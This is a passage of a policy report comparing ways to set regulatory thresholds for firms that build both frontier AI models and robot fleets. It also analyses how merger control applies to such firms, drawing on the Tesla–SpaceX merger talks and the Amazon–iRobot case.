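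The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, sets thresholds for compute, revenue and expenditure. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a Commerce official could raise all three by rule. Higher thresholds would spare smaller developers as computing gets cheaper, but raising them cannot extend the rules to a small robot model that falls below them.

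| Law or bill | Threshold | How the line can move |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, for general-purpose models | The Commission can amend it or designate models below it |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue, affiliates included | New legislation, after yearly recommendations |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California, from January 2027 | Yearly recommendations from 2028 |
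| FRONTIER Act, July text | Compute, revenue and expenditure | Upwards, by rule |

### Why a robot control model falls below the line

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about twice as much work to correct the parameters, which makes six operations in all. For a robot control model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

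6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 1/120 of the EU threshold and 1/1,200 of California's. To reach the EU threshold, the developer would need to train a model of the same size on about 238 trillion tokens, roughly sixteen times as many as Meta used for Llama 3, or use the same data to train a model with more than 800 billion parameters, which would be far too large to run quickly on the chip inside a robot.

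Epoch AI estimates that the largest manipulation models use about 1% of the compute of frontier models in other fields. If that ratio holds, they will reach 10^25 FLOP when frontier models use 10^27. The EU's fixed threshold might therefore eventually cover these models, if they count as general-purpose. A model that outputs only movements might not, and it might not meet California's test of general output either.

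Control models that descend from frontier models are harder to classify. California counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so an integrated firm that fine-tuned its own frontier model to move a robot would probably still have a frontier model. But the firm could instead train a small model on the large one's outputs (distillation). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists the compute used to generate such synthetic data among the things lawmakers would have to decide whether to count. It is also unclear whether a robot maker that fine-tunes another company's frontier model is a frontier developer, since California defines the term by the computing power that "the person has used".

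A firm that used a frontier model only in its own robots would also owe no release report in California, because the state's act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A large developer would still have to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send the state a summary, normally every three months. The act doesn't settle whether a sister company is a third party, which matters when one company trains the model and another under the same owner builds the robots.

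### Whether embodiment justifies a separate threshold

Legislators chose training compute as a stand-in for abilities such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a network. It works tolerably well because larger general-purpose models tend to be better at these things. But the harm a robot can do also depends on its weight, its speed, where it works and how many other robots run the same software. A small model controlling robots in 500,000 homes could injure more people than a much larger one in a single laboratory, so a threshold that ignores these factors will sometimes cover the wrong firm.

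President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set different reporting thresholds for different kinds of AI model. Developers had to report general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Supporters of a separate threshold for robots can fairly cite this precedent, since robots move among people.

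Compute is probably a worse proxy for danger in robots than in biological models. More compute presumably makes a biological model better at the dangerous task, but more training may make a robot less likely to crush somebody's hand. If so, a compute threshold would put the heaviest burden on the developer that had trained its model most thoroughly. Compute still works as a proxy for the risk of hijacking and misuse, where a more capable robot can do more harm, but accidents are the risk with the most evidence.

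A lower threshold would also impose the wrong duties. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or done something without meaningful human oversight that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or assault. The definition would cover a frontier model that used robots to attack a crowd, but probably not a faulty update that made household robots drop pans on people, however many it hurt. If California only lowered its threshold, a robot maker would have to write a framework about biological weapons but would have no new duty to test its updates.

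So a separate threshold is justified only if separate duties come with it. The five designs below measure different things, and each suits some duties better than others.

### Leaving robots to product law

The first design adds no threshold. Product and workplace law apply to the first robot as much as to the millionth, so nobody has to argue about where a threshold falls or pay lawyers to stay below it.

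Product law is weakest on over-the-air updates, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's contrast between medicines and financial services helps explain why. A drug already on the market does not usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A robot that receives over-the-air updates resembles the financial product, because its safety depends on how well the manufacturer runs its update system every week. An authority that examines one version of the robot learns only a little about how well the manufacturer does this.

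In the United States, a firm can avoid much of product law by retaining ownership of its robots and selling their work, for example by charging a warehouse for each part moved. Oversight would then fall to workplace inspectors, who see one site at a time.

### A lower compute line for models that drive machines

This design keeps the structure of existing law and changes one number. Developers can estimate compute before training, so they know whether the law will apply to them. An agency that already checks compute would need few new skills.

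The threshold would have to be very low, since even the executive order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models would miss the 7-billion-parameter model above. Training with 10^22 operations would cost about $17,000, assuming a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. On the same assumptions, training at California's threshold for frontier models would cost about $174 million. A rule that starts at $17,000 would apply to many university groups, including some that own only one robot arm.

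Legislators would also have to define what it means for a model to drive a machine. A broad definition might include lifts, thermostats and dishwashers. Texas nearly made a similar mistake in 2025 with HB 1709, a bill on automated decisions that affect consumers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill was worded so broadly that a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment.

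A developer can stay below the threshold by dividing the work among several models, such as one for walking, one for grasping and one for planning. Galbot already divides its models by task, presumably for engineering reasons, so a regulator could hardly treat the division as proof of evasion. The law could apply the threshold to all the models on one robot combined, but it would then need a rule for models that the robot uses over a network.

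### A threshold based on fleet size

A count of robots tracks risk directly, because the expected injuries from a faulty update or a break-in rise roughly in line with the number of machines. Outsiders can also check the count against sales, serial numbers and network records. The Californian department that reviews SB 53's definitions must consider whether outsiders can verify them and whether firms can tell in advance that the law will apply, and a robot count does well on both criteria.

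Similar ideas appear in other technology law. Toner and Fist, who summarised expert workshops held in 2023, include a model's "level of integration into society" among the criteria that could supplement compute. They compare it to the EU's category of very large online platforms, which depends on the number of users.

A threshold based only on the number of robots treats all robots alike. The 7,000 DJI vacuums that a stranger could control were a serious privacy problem, but they could not have done what 7,000 humanoids could. Such a threshold would apply the strictest rules to a vacuum maker but exempt a firm with a few thousand strong, agile robots. It would also take effect late, because by the time a fleet is large, its owner has already decided who can send updates and who can overrule that person.

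Firms can most easily avoid the threshold by dividing their fleet among subsidiaries or giving customers a nominal right to manage their own software. A rule for counting robots can address both tactics if it applies regardless of who owns them.

### Combining mobility, dexterity and onboard computing

Legislators could also base a trigger on the combination that Vermeer and colleagues at RAND singled out: mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence. The rules would cover a robot that could move through a building unaided, use tools made for human hands and run its model without a network connection. Each condition would exclude many robots. A factory arm cannot leave its base, a delivery robot cannot open a locked cabinet, and a robot that depends on a data centre stops working as intended when someone cuts the connection.

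This threshold comes closest to measuring how dangerous a single robot could be, and it would let developers of simpler machines carry on as before. Read strictly, it would cover almost nothing today, not even Optimus. That makes it easy to adopt now, but the rules could start to apply quite suddenly when one supplier began selling a better hand or chip.

The threshold for computing would be the hardest to set. A regulator might define it in operations per second, but developers keep getting more out of small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024 that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A chip that cannot run a dangerous model this year may therefore be able to run one next year.

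They also warn that a law that takes effect when a model shows a dangerous property gives developers a reason not to look for that property. This is less of a problem for a robot's hands and wheels, which an inspector can test, than for what the model can do with them.

The combination would miss cars and drones because they have no hands, even though RAND used these vehicles in its own port scenario. A manufacturer could also avoid it by moving the computer off the robot, for example to a cabinet in the same building. The robot would be just as capable but would no longer have enough onboard computing to count.

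### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the developer rather than the individual model. Their illustrative wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They think the frontier in the United States consists of five to ten firms.

Much of the case for a threshold based on company spending is that training compute has become a worse measure of a model's capability. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have made models more capable by giving them more time to work on each question, which adds nothing to training compute. Many small models working together may also be as dangerous as one large model. Developers disagree about what to count as training compute, such as whether to include runs that fail and restart. Company spending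 changes more slowly than technology, and legislators can follow it more easily.

The proposal has another advantage for integrated firms. Under a law based on models, regulators have to define what counts as a new model, and that question would come up constantly for a fleet that gets a fresh control model every few weeks. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals, and before any major decision likely to add substantially to capabilities or to the risk of severe harm. An overseer could then ask about the entire process, including the sister models, which staff can approve an update and how the update keys are protected, without first proving that any one model crossed a threshold.

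Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach could be underinclusive if dangerous abilities spread to firms behind the frontier. This is already a problem for robots, since a company can put 200,000 machines into service while spending far less than $1 billion on AI. Their definition also refers to models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a firm could book much of its AI budget as work on walking and grasping and argue that none of that spending counts. This looks easier than splitting the company, which Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to notice because there are so few firms to watch.

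They also mention a compromise in which a single model above 10^26 FLOP brings the entire company under the rules. California already does a little of this by requiring a large developer's framework to cover security and internal governance as well as its models. The compromise would still have the problems of measuring compute, but legislators could adopt it by amending existing laws.

### Counting affiliates, joint ventures and suppliers

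A numerical threshold gives firms a reason to stay just below it. Toner and Fist note that American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and that many people have responded by making several smaller ones. An integrated firm that spends $1.8 billion a year on AI could likewise divide the work between two companies that each spend $900 million.

California's SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's, so a small subsidiary of a rich company cannot stay below the $500 million threshold just because its own revenue is low. An affiliate is a person who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The law does not add up affiliates' training compute, and it does not treat a developer's robot-building affiliate as a developer too. If SpaceX trains a frontier model, Tesla's revenue can count toward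 the threshold, but Tesla acquires no duties for its robots.

The act doesn't define control. A majority-vote test would treat SpaceX and Tesla as unrelated, because Musk has only 20% of the votes in Tesla. Other areas of law use wider tests, which Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest borrowing. American banking law presumes control at 25% of a class of voting shares and allows regulators to find a controlling influence below that. The integrated enterprise test in labour law is based on shared operations, shared management, central control of labour relations and common ownership. Tesla and SpaceX have the same chief executive and Tesla's cars use Grok, which would count towards meeting the labour test but might not be enough.

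New York goes further on joint ventures by defining a person to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that trained a model together could count as one developer. Large developers that are privately held must also disclose everyone with an interest of 5% or more, but publicly traded ones must disclose only those with 50% or more. A publicly traded developer might therefore not have to disclose a founder who controls it through shares with extra votes but owns less than half of it.

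None of these rules counts robots. A fleet threshold needs its own method, and one that starts from command would be harder to escape than one that starts from ownership:

1. Count every robot whose behaviour the company can change remotely, whether by an update, a hosted model or direct commands. A customer's right to refuse updates does not take the robot out of the count.
2. Add the robots of all companies under common control, judging control by votes, by the power to appoint or dismiss directors, and by who gives the orders in practice.
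3. Count a joint venture's robots in full for each parent that can direct or veto its software, and name one parent to carry out the duties.
4. Count a supplier only if it can still change the robots after delivery.
5. Use the highest total of the past twelve months, so that a firm cannot switch off or sell robots just before the date of the count.

The third step counts a jointly owned fleet in full for each parent, which may seem harsh, since many accounting rules would give each parent only its share. Suppose two manufacturers have 6,000 robots each and jointly own a third company with 7,000. If each parent counts half of the joint fleet, each has 9,500 and stays below a threshold of 10,000, so the rule would cover none of the 19,000 robots. If each counts the joint fleet in full, both have 13,000 and exceed the threshold. An investor with a veto over the budget but no say over software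 would not have to count the joint fleet's robots.

The fourth step keeps the rule from extending to every company in the supply chain. A company that sells a motor or a chip cannot alter a fleet after the sale, whereas one that hosts a model in its own data centre can alter every robot that uses the model, even if it has never built a robot. Nvidia would fall somewhere in between, depending on whether a manufacturer can examine and refuse a new version of GR00T. Suppliers below the threshold could still have to tell manufacturers about faults they find. Merger law's notification thresholds serve a different purpose and would be a poor guide to who controls a fleet.

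### Three firms under the five designs

Three invented firms show how much depends on the choice:

- The integrated firm has trained a frontier model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and spends $6 billion a year on AI. It keeps 12,000 humanoids with dexterous hands in its own factories, and they run the 7-billion-parameter control model on board.
- The robot maker has sold 200,000 wheeled robots with simple grippers. Its control model is the same size, and it spends $150 million a year on AI.
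- The licensing lab has trained a frontier model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spends $4 billion a year on AI. It owns no robots, but other companies' 150,000 robots take instructions from the model in its data centre.

Current compute thresholds cover the integrated firm and the lab but not the robot maker. The table assumes thresholds of 10^22 FLOP for models that control machines, 10,000 robots for fleet size and $1 billion for company spending.

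| Design | Integrated firm | Robot maker | Licensing lab | Whom it misses | Whom it burdens needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product law only | Mostly workplace rules at its own sites | Covered as a manufacturer | Little or nothing | The lab, and whoever runs the integrated firm's updates | Nobody new |
| Lower compute line | Covered | Covered | Covered if its instructions count as driving | Fleets that run on several smaller models | University groups and start-ups with a few robots |
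| Fleet size | Covered | Covered | Covered only if the count follows command | Small fleets of very capable robots | Makers of vacuums and other weak machines |
| Mobility, dexterity and onboard computing | Covered, on a loose reading of the computing test | Missed, because of its grippers | Missed, because its model runs elsewhere | Cars, drones and large fleets of simpler robots | A hospital that tests one advanced humanoid |
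| Company spending | Covered | Missed | Covered | Robot makers with modest AI budgets | The lab, if every covered firm has to carry out robot duties |

Every design except product law covers the integrated firm as a developer or fleet operator. The other two firms are harder to cover. Only the fleet count and the lower compute threshold can cover both, and the fleet count does so without including anyone who trains a small model for a single machine. It needs one correction, an exemption for robots too light or weak to injure anyone seriously. Mobility and dexterity could help define that exemption, and some of the wording could come from the Federal Communications Commission's definition of an advanced robotic device, though that definition was written for trade purposes.

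On this evidence, legislators would do best to use two independent triggers. A company-level trigger, based on spending or on having trained a frontier model, would impose duties concerning the model. A trigger based on fleet size would impose duties concerning updates, security and command. The robot maker would have only the fleet duties, so it would not have to write about biological weapons. The lab would have the model duties, plus responsibility for changes to the model it hosts. An integrated firm would have both sets of duties and would also have to explain how its frontier model affects its fleet, which neither of the others could do alone.

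There is still a respectable case for waiting, because fleets of humanoids are small and no injury data shows that a threshold of 10,000 robots is better than one of 5,000 or 50,000. A light duty to register could start lower, at perhaps 1,000 robots, and cover only their number, their type and the names of those who can send them updates. China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, so at most twelve of its manufacturers could have built 1,000 or more that year. Toner and Fist reached a similar view about frontier models in 2023, judging that measures to give the government better information were ready to implement but that licences and prescribed safety measures were not.

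California's yearly review could not by itself create a trigger based on robot fleets, because the Department of Technology may recommend changes to only three definitions, all of which concern frontier models and their developers. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might come to pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. A fleet trigger would have to come through such legislation.

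## Reviewing mergers and common control under competition law

Competition law can affect whether a firm that builds both frontier AI and robots comes to exist, whereas AI laws impose duties on firms that already do. Authorities can block an acquisition that would harm competition, for instance by raising prices or slowing the development of better products. The reviewer determines whether the parties must notify the authority of the deal, which markets it affects, whether the combined firm could shut out its rivals and would gain by doing so, and what remedy would prevent this.

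### The Tesla and SpaceX talks

Tesla and SpaceX discussed a merger that would have given competition authorities a very large deal to review. In October 2026, after Musk had called a merger a good idea, both companies confirmed that their boards had formed special committees. SpaceX's committee would evaluate a combination, and Tesla's would explore "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Musk argued that combining the companies would let them cooperate more closely on chip design, robotics and software (Rao and Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*). Xinhua's *Tesla, SpaceX terminate merger talks over valuation disagreements* (2026) reports that the talks ended and that Musk said he took no part in them because of a conflict of interest.

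The companies ended the talks on 7 December and dissolved the committees. In their filings, Tesla cited valuation among the points of disagreement and SpaceX cited "price and other terms", according to ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026). Stumpf's *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All* puts Tesla's market value at $1.62 trillion and SpaceX's at $1.79 trillion. Jon McNeill, a former president at Tesla, thought SpaceX would have had to pay a 20% to 30% premium on Tesla's share price, which had already risen by about 15%. A 20% premium would have been about $324 billion.

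The companies never agreed on terms, so no authority ruled on the deal. It is still a useful case, partly because McNeill thinks the odds are high that they will revisit it within six months.

### Whether the parties have to notify the deal

In the United States, the parties to a large deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before closing. In 2026, deals above $535.5 million need a filing whatever the size of the parties, and deals between $133.9 million and that figure need one only if the parties are large enough, according to Compute Law Blog's *Antitrust and HSR review for AI data center deals*. The parties then wait 30 days, or longer if the agencies send a detailed demand for information, known as a second request. The agencies have to go to court to stop a deal, according to The Global Legal Post's *Merger Control Law Guide* (2026).

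Deals between companies with the same controlling owner are exempt from American merger notification. The rules treat an ultimate owner and everything it controls as a single person. Control of a corporation generally means holding at least half of the votes or a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. Consilium Law, a legal commentary site, applies the exemption to SpaceX's purchase of the frontier AI developer xAI, a deal with a stated value of $1.25 trillion, reasoning that no filing was necessary if Musk was the ultimate owner of both companies. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the two as under common control, but it does so to explain the accounts.

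A merger with Tesla would have been different. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) reports that Musk holds 84.3% of the votes before the share offering and about 83.6% after it. Tesla reports that he beneficially owned 20.3% of its shares at the end of 2025, including about 304 million he could obtain by exercising options. Without those, his 413 million shares came to about 13% of the total, calculated on the same basis.

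Either percentage is far below half, so American merger law treats Tesla as separate from Musk's other companies. Tesla had to notify the agencies before it bought its small stake in SpaceX, according to Analytics Insight's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Equity After FTC Clearance*. By contrast, the business news site PYMNTS reports that FTC records name Musk himself as the buyer of Mesh Optical Technologies, because under the rules the buyer is whoever ultimately controls the acquiring company.

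Under the EU's main test, the parties must notify the European Commission if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each turn over more than €250 million in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk was asked why Tesla and SpaceX are still separate companies*). Tesla meets the €250 million threshold on its European car sales alone. SpaceX publishes no European figure, but it sells its Starlink internet service in most member states. The parties could not have closed the deal until the Commission cleared it.

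European law also defines control more broadly, as the ability to exercise decisive influence. A minority shareholder can have that influence if so few others vote that their stake usually wins. A broad definition helps an AI regulator who wants to count affiliates together, but it can prevent a merger authority from reviewing a deal, because a deal between two companies that one person already controls counts as an internal reorganisation. Musk's stake in Tesla is probably too small to meet even the European test, so the Commission would have had a deal to review.

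China's approval might also have been necessary, according to *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance* (Dina, 2026). In Texas, where both companies have their headquarters, a 1983 state law might have let the attorney general slow the merger, according to *Texas’ Next Attorney General Vows “Tremendous Scrutiny” of a Tesla–SpaceX Merger* (Ehsan, 2026). The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *德州候任总检察长称将严格审查特斯拉与SpaceX的潜在合并交易* (2026), quotes the incoming attorney general, Democrat Nathan Johnson, as saying that Musk's money and ties to the Republican Party had won Musk considerable favour.

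Another Chinese outlet, 新浪财经, relays an American report that raised the opposite doubt about Washington in *美媒：SpaceX与特斯拉的合并或面临反垄断审查* (2026). The report questioned whether agencies aligned with President Trump would confront a major Republican donor. Critics would have suspected a political motive whichever way an authority decided, which is a good reason for a reviewer to publish the evidence and calculations.

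Some acquisitions fall outside these tests. The American thresholds depend mainly on a deal's value and the European ones on turnover. Investors valued the robot maker Figure at $39 billion in 2025, when it had little revenue. Its sale would far exceed the American threshold but might fall below the European one, although some member states can require review of smaller deals.

A firm can also gain another company's technology and staff without buying the company. HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) describes how Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of the chip designer Groq and agreed to hire its key employees, apparently without notifying the antitrust agencies. Two senators suggested in March 2026 that this might break the American rule against structuring a deal to avoid review. A frontier developer could do the same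 with a robot start-up by hiring its engineers and licensing its control model, leaving little of the company behind.

American agencies can investigate deals that needed no notification, even long after closing, as Justus, Dunlop and colleagues (2026) explain in *Merger Control 2026*. But undoing an old deal is difficult. In its best-known attempt, the FTC sued Facebook in 2021 over past acquisitions, and a judge ruled against the agency in 2025.

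### Which markets the deal affects

Authorities define a market by asking what customers would switch to. Suppose a single company sold every humanoid and raised the price by 5% to 10%. If the increase lost money because too many warehouses bought wheeled robots instead, humanoids would not be a market of their own. Barriers to imported robots can also narrow the market, because they shelter domestic firms from foreign competition.

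For Tesla and SpaceX, a reviewer could begin with this list:

| Market | What the two companies have | Who might depend on it | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Grok | Carmakers and robot makers that rent a model | Several rival frontier models, and Chinese models that anyone can download |
| Computing capacity | SpaceX's COLOSSUS sites and Tesla's Cortex sites | AI developers such as Anthropic | Cloud companies, developers' own data centres |
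| Robots | Optimus, with no outside sales | Factories and warehouses, in future | Figure, Unitree and many other makers |
| Parts | Tesla's batteries, chips from the planned Terafab plant | Data centres, possibly other robot makers | Other battery makers, Nvidia's onboard computers |
| Fleet data | Recordings from Tesla's cars and training robots | Developers of robot control models | Rivals' own fleets, shared training centres, simulation |

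Reviewers usually look at market share, but it is of little use for robots that Tesla does not yet sell. They would have to judge Tesla as a future competitor, relying more on its production lines and trials than on its targets.

The two companies overlap in some markets. Parekh relays a Financial Times report that the negotiators were sorting out overlaps in AI models, chip design and data centres. Customers lose a choice when competitors merge, but they would probably have lost little here, since Tesla has no general-purpose frontier model to sell against Grok.

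Computing capacity deserves more attention because SpaceX sells it to a direct rival. Anthropic's contract is worth $15 billion a year, while SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025 was $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue by cutting Anthropic off, at least until it found another customer. But the contract gives Anthropic only 90 days' protection, and a merged firm with robots to train might use the capacity itself.

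### Fleet data as a competitive advantage

A rival can rent computers and buy motors, but it can buy Tesla's recordings only if Tesla agrees to sell them. A merger would have put those recordings in the same company as xAI, which develops Grok. Outlook Business' *Tesla Shareholders Approve Elon Musk’s Record $1 Tn Pay Package* makes a similar point about Tesla's earlier plan to invest in xAI, from which xAI stood to gain a customer and a source of data.

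The recordings' value to a competitor depends on how quickly extra data stops helping. Suppose a robot's failure rate falls by 20% each time the data grows tenfold. If a firm with 100,000 robots has a failure rate of 10%, a rival with 10,000 similar robots would have a rate of 12.5%. At 300 attempts a day, the larger firm's robot would fail 30 times and the rival's about 38 times. Many customers might accept the extra failures for a lower price. If the failure rate instead halved with each tenfold increase, the rival's robot would fail 60 times a day, and the rival might never sell enough robots to catch up.

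A reviewer can ask the firm to test which case is closer to the truth. Its engineers would train the same control model on a tenth, half and all of the recordings, then test each version on the same tasks in buildings that do not appear in the recordings. They could also compare the whole fleet's data with an equal amount from a training centre, to see whether a rival needs a large fleet. The age of the data matters too, since recordings made with an old robot hand may be of little use for a new one.

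Tesla has a lot of driving data, but it is uncertain how much that helps a robot grip a part. In 2026 Tesla's data advantage in humanoids is mostly a forecast, and customers' rights to take their robots' recordings to a competitor could weaken it.

### Whether the firm could shut out rivals

A vertical merger joins a supplier and its customer. In *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny* (Gold, 2026), a former Justice Department official said that the antitrust risks of a Tesla and SpaceX merger were real, but that regulators see vertical mergers as good for competition because they can make supply chains more efficient. Part of the gain comes from pricing. If a developer charges a robot maker $2,000 for each copy of a control model, the robot maker passes at least some of that on to customers. The merged firm has no reason to charge itself $2,000 for a copy that costs almost nothing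 to make, so it can sell the robot for less and still earn more. Its engineers can also design the model and the robot together.

The danger is foreclosure, which means cutting rivals off from an input or a customer they need to compete. According to 新浪财经, the official gave the example of a future in which only Tesla's cars could use SpaceX technology such as Starlink. Other makers of electric or self-driving cars might then suffer, and the authorities might try to block the merger.

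Foreclosure is a real threat only if rivals lack a good substitute. Most cars already connect through mobile networks, so losing Starlink would hurt mainly in remote places. A robot maker that lost Grok could rent another frontier model. Neither Tesla nor SpaceX is known to license a robot control model to outsiders, so nobody depends on one. As of December 2026, the case that rivals would be foreclosed looks weak in most of these markets. Terafab could change that if robot makers came to rely on its chips, but the plant is not yet finished.

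A merged firm could disadvantage rival robot makers without cutting off their supply, by giving them each new version of its AI model three months late or charging them more. It would also learn their plans, because a customer has to tell its supplier how many robots it will build and what they must do. The FTC raised a similar concern in 2021, when it sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. Nvidia gave up the purchase in 2022, so authorities can stop a vertical deal when rivals clearly depend on the supplier being bought.

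### Whether it would pay to do so

Suppose a firm licenses its control model to rival robot makers for 50,000 robots a year and earns $2,000 on each. It also sells its own robot, at a margin of $8,000. If it stops licensing and the rivals have no other model, it loses all of the licence income:

50,000 × $2,000 = $100 million

Some of the rivals' customers then buy the firm's own robot, while others choose a different kind of machine or keep their workers. If 30% of the sales move to the firm, it gains:

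50,000 × 30% × $8,000 = $120 million

The firm therefore earns $20 million a year more by cutting off its rivals. It breaks even if 25% of their sales move to it, which is the licence income divided by its own margin ($2,000 ÷ $8,000). If a smaller share moves, it earns more by continuing to supply them.

The result is close enough that modest changes reverse it:

| Assumption | Lost | Gained | Net result |
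|---|---|---|---|
| The original figures | $100 million | $120 million | +$20 million |
| The firm's own margin is $6,000 | $100 million | $90 million | −$10 million |
| Half of the rivals' robots switch to another supplier's model | $100 million | $60 million | −$40 million |
| Recordings from each of the firm's own robots are worth another $1,000 | $100 million | $135 million | +$35 million |
| Recordings from the rivals' licensed robots are worth $1,000 each as well | $150 million | $135 million | −$15 million |

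The third row shows why a reviewer should look for substitutes before doing any arithmetic. If Nvidia or another supplier can serve half the robots, only 25,000 sales could move, and half of those would have to move for the firm to break even.

Data can strengthen or weaken a firm's incentive to stop supplying rival robot makers. A firm that learns only from its own robots has an additional reason to take its rivals' customers. But if its licences let it collect recordings from rivals' robots, it would lose that data by refusing to supply those rivals. A reviewer should therefore read the data clause in each licence along with the price.

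The share of sales that would move is the hardest number to estimate. Lost bids, customer surveys and past shortages can help, but humanoids have almost no sales history. The firm's managers may also accept a loss for several years if they expect the rivals to close. A small positive or negative result is therefore weak evidence of whether the merger would cause harm. A small positive result is even weaker evidence of harm if the merger would also lower the price of the firm's own robots.

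### What remedy would work

Competition authorities generally prefer divestiture, the sale of part of the business, because it removes the reason to harm rivals and needs little supervision afterwards. *Merger Antitrust Law*, a set of Georgetown class notes (Collins, 2026), lists the drawbacks for the seller: the sale usually has to happen quickly, the authority may accept only a few buyers, the seller gets a lower price, and the merged firm loses whatever it would have gained by keeping the business.

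Robots add a difficulty because their control models improve through recordings from the fleet. A buyer who gets the model without the fleet may have an outdated model within months. Selling the model together with part of the fleet would be more likely to create a lasting competitor, though customers would have to accept a new company sending updates to their machines.

The other remedy is a promise about conduct. In the example, the firm could promise to license its control model for ten years, at no more than $2,000 and on terms as good as those its own robot division gets. The promise would have to cover quality as well as price. To be workable, it might require the firm to give rivals every new version of the model on the same day as its own fleet, keep the staff who handle rivals' plans away from the robot division, and give an independent monitor access to the release records.

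The Commission accepted promises of this kind when Google bought the watch maker Fitbit. Google promised that for ten years it would store European users' health data separately from its advertising data and let other companies' software keep its access to Fitbit data. An authority might demand something similar for fleet recordings. But checking whether one database feeds an advertising system is easier than checking whether a rival's version of a control model is slightly worse at picking up glass.

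### Amazon and iRobot

In August 2022, Amazon agreed to buy iRobot, the American maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, for about $1.7 billion. The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation in July 2023. It was concerned that Amazon could use its online shop against other makers of robot vacuums, and that data from iRobot's users could strengthen Amazon's position as a marketplace. Its formal objections in November focused on the shop. Amazon could have removed rival vacuums from its listings, shown them less prominently, withheld labels such as "Works with Alexa" or made advertising more expensive. The Commission provisionally concluded that this would have been profitable, because Amazon stood to gain more from extra Roomba sales than it would lose on rivals' products.

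This was the other kind of foreclosure, in which rivals lose a route to customers rather than an input. The incentive is calculated the same way, with Amazon's commission on a rival's vacuum replacing the licence fee.

Amazon abandoned the purchase in January 2024, saying it saw no path to approval in the EU. No authority had formally prohibited the deal. Amazon paid iRobot a $94 million termination fee, and iRobot announced it would cut about 31% of its staff. iRobot's revenue had already fallen from about $1.56 billion in 2021 to $890 million in 2023 as competitors, many of them Chinese, took its customers, and it fell again in 2024.

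iRobot had borrowed $200 million to keep operating during the long review. Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured its vacuums, later bought that debt. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy under a plan to hand its shares to Picea. The transfer was completed in January 2026, giving Picea control of a company that stores maps of millions of customers' homes. iRobot said it would put American customers' data under a separate American subsidiary.

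European regulators were not solely responsible for iRobot's failure. The company was shrinking before they objected, and Amazon might have cut it back too. The review also achieved its aim, since other makers kept selling vacuums through Amazon on the old terms. But an authority that opposes a deal should consider what will happen to the target if it stays independent. If bankruptcy is likely, the authority can ask who else would buy the company and its data. It can also finish faster, since seventeen months is a long wait for a firm that is losing customers.

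The case also shows that a competition authority has little control over who ends up with data. The Commission's objections kept millions of floor plans from Amazon, but the Commission had no part in choosing the next owner.

### What merger control does not reach

Merger control applies when companies combine. Tesla designed its Optimus robot, including the chip and software, largely in-house, so no authority had a deal to examine. SpaceX could also start building robots in-house without a merger review. EU and US laws against abuse by dominant firms do cover companies that grew on their own. But the authority must first show that the firm dominates a market, which is hard when the market barely exists, and cases often last for years.

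The test also excludes safety. If a merger would let one untested update reach a million robots, a reviewer could not object on that ground unless the danger also reduced competition. A remedy could make robots less safe. If an authority orders a firm to license its control model to every manufacturer that asks, some will put it into machines they test badly.

Merger review's largest omission is political balance, given the risk that one person could command both the model and the robots. Parekh estimates that Musk would have held about 74% of the votes in a combined company if he had kept the SpaceX shares that carry ten votes each. Tesla's other shareholders can outvote him today but could not have done so after a merger. This change might have mattered more for command of the Optimus fleet than anything to do with Starlink or chips, but neither the FTC nor the Commission could have blocked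 the deal because of it.

Legislators could make command of a large robot fleet a ground for intervening in a merger. British ministers can already intervene in mergers that threaten media plurality, and EU law lets member states protect media plurality and public security alongside the Commission's review. The new power would need narrow criteria, such as a minimum fleet size and a finding that no one could remove the person in charge, because a government could otherwise use it to reward friends and punish opponents. Events in Texas and Washington in 2026 show how readily people suspect governments of doing so.

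### Rules for firms that stay separate or grow alone

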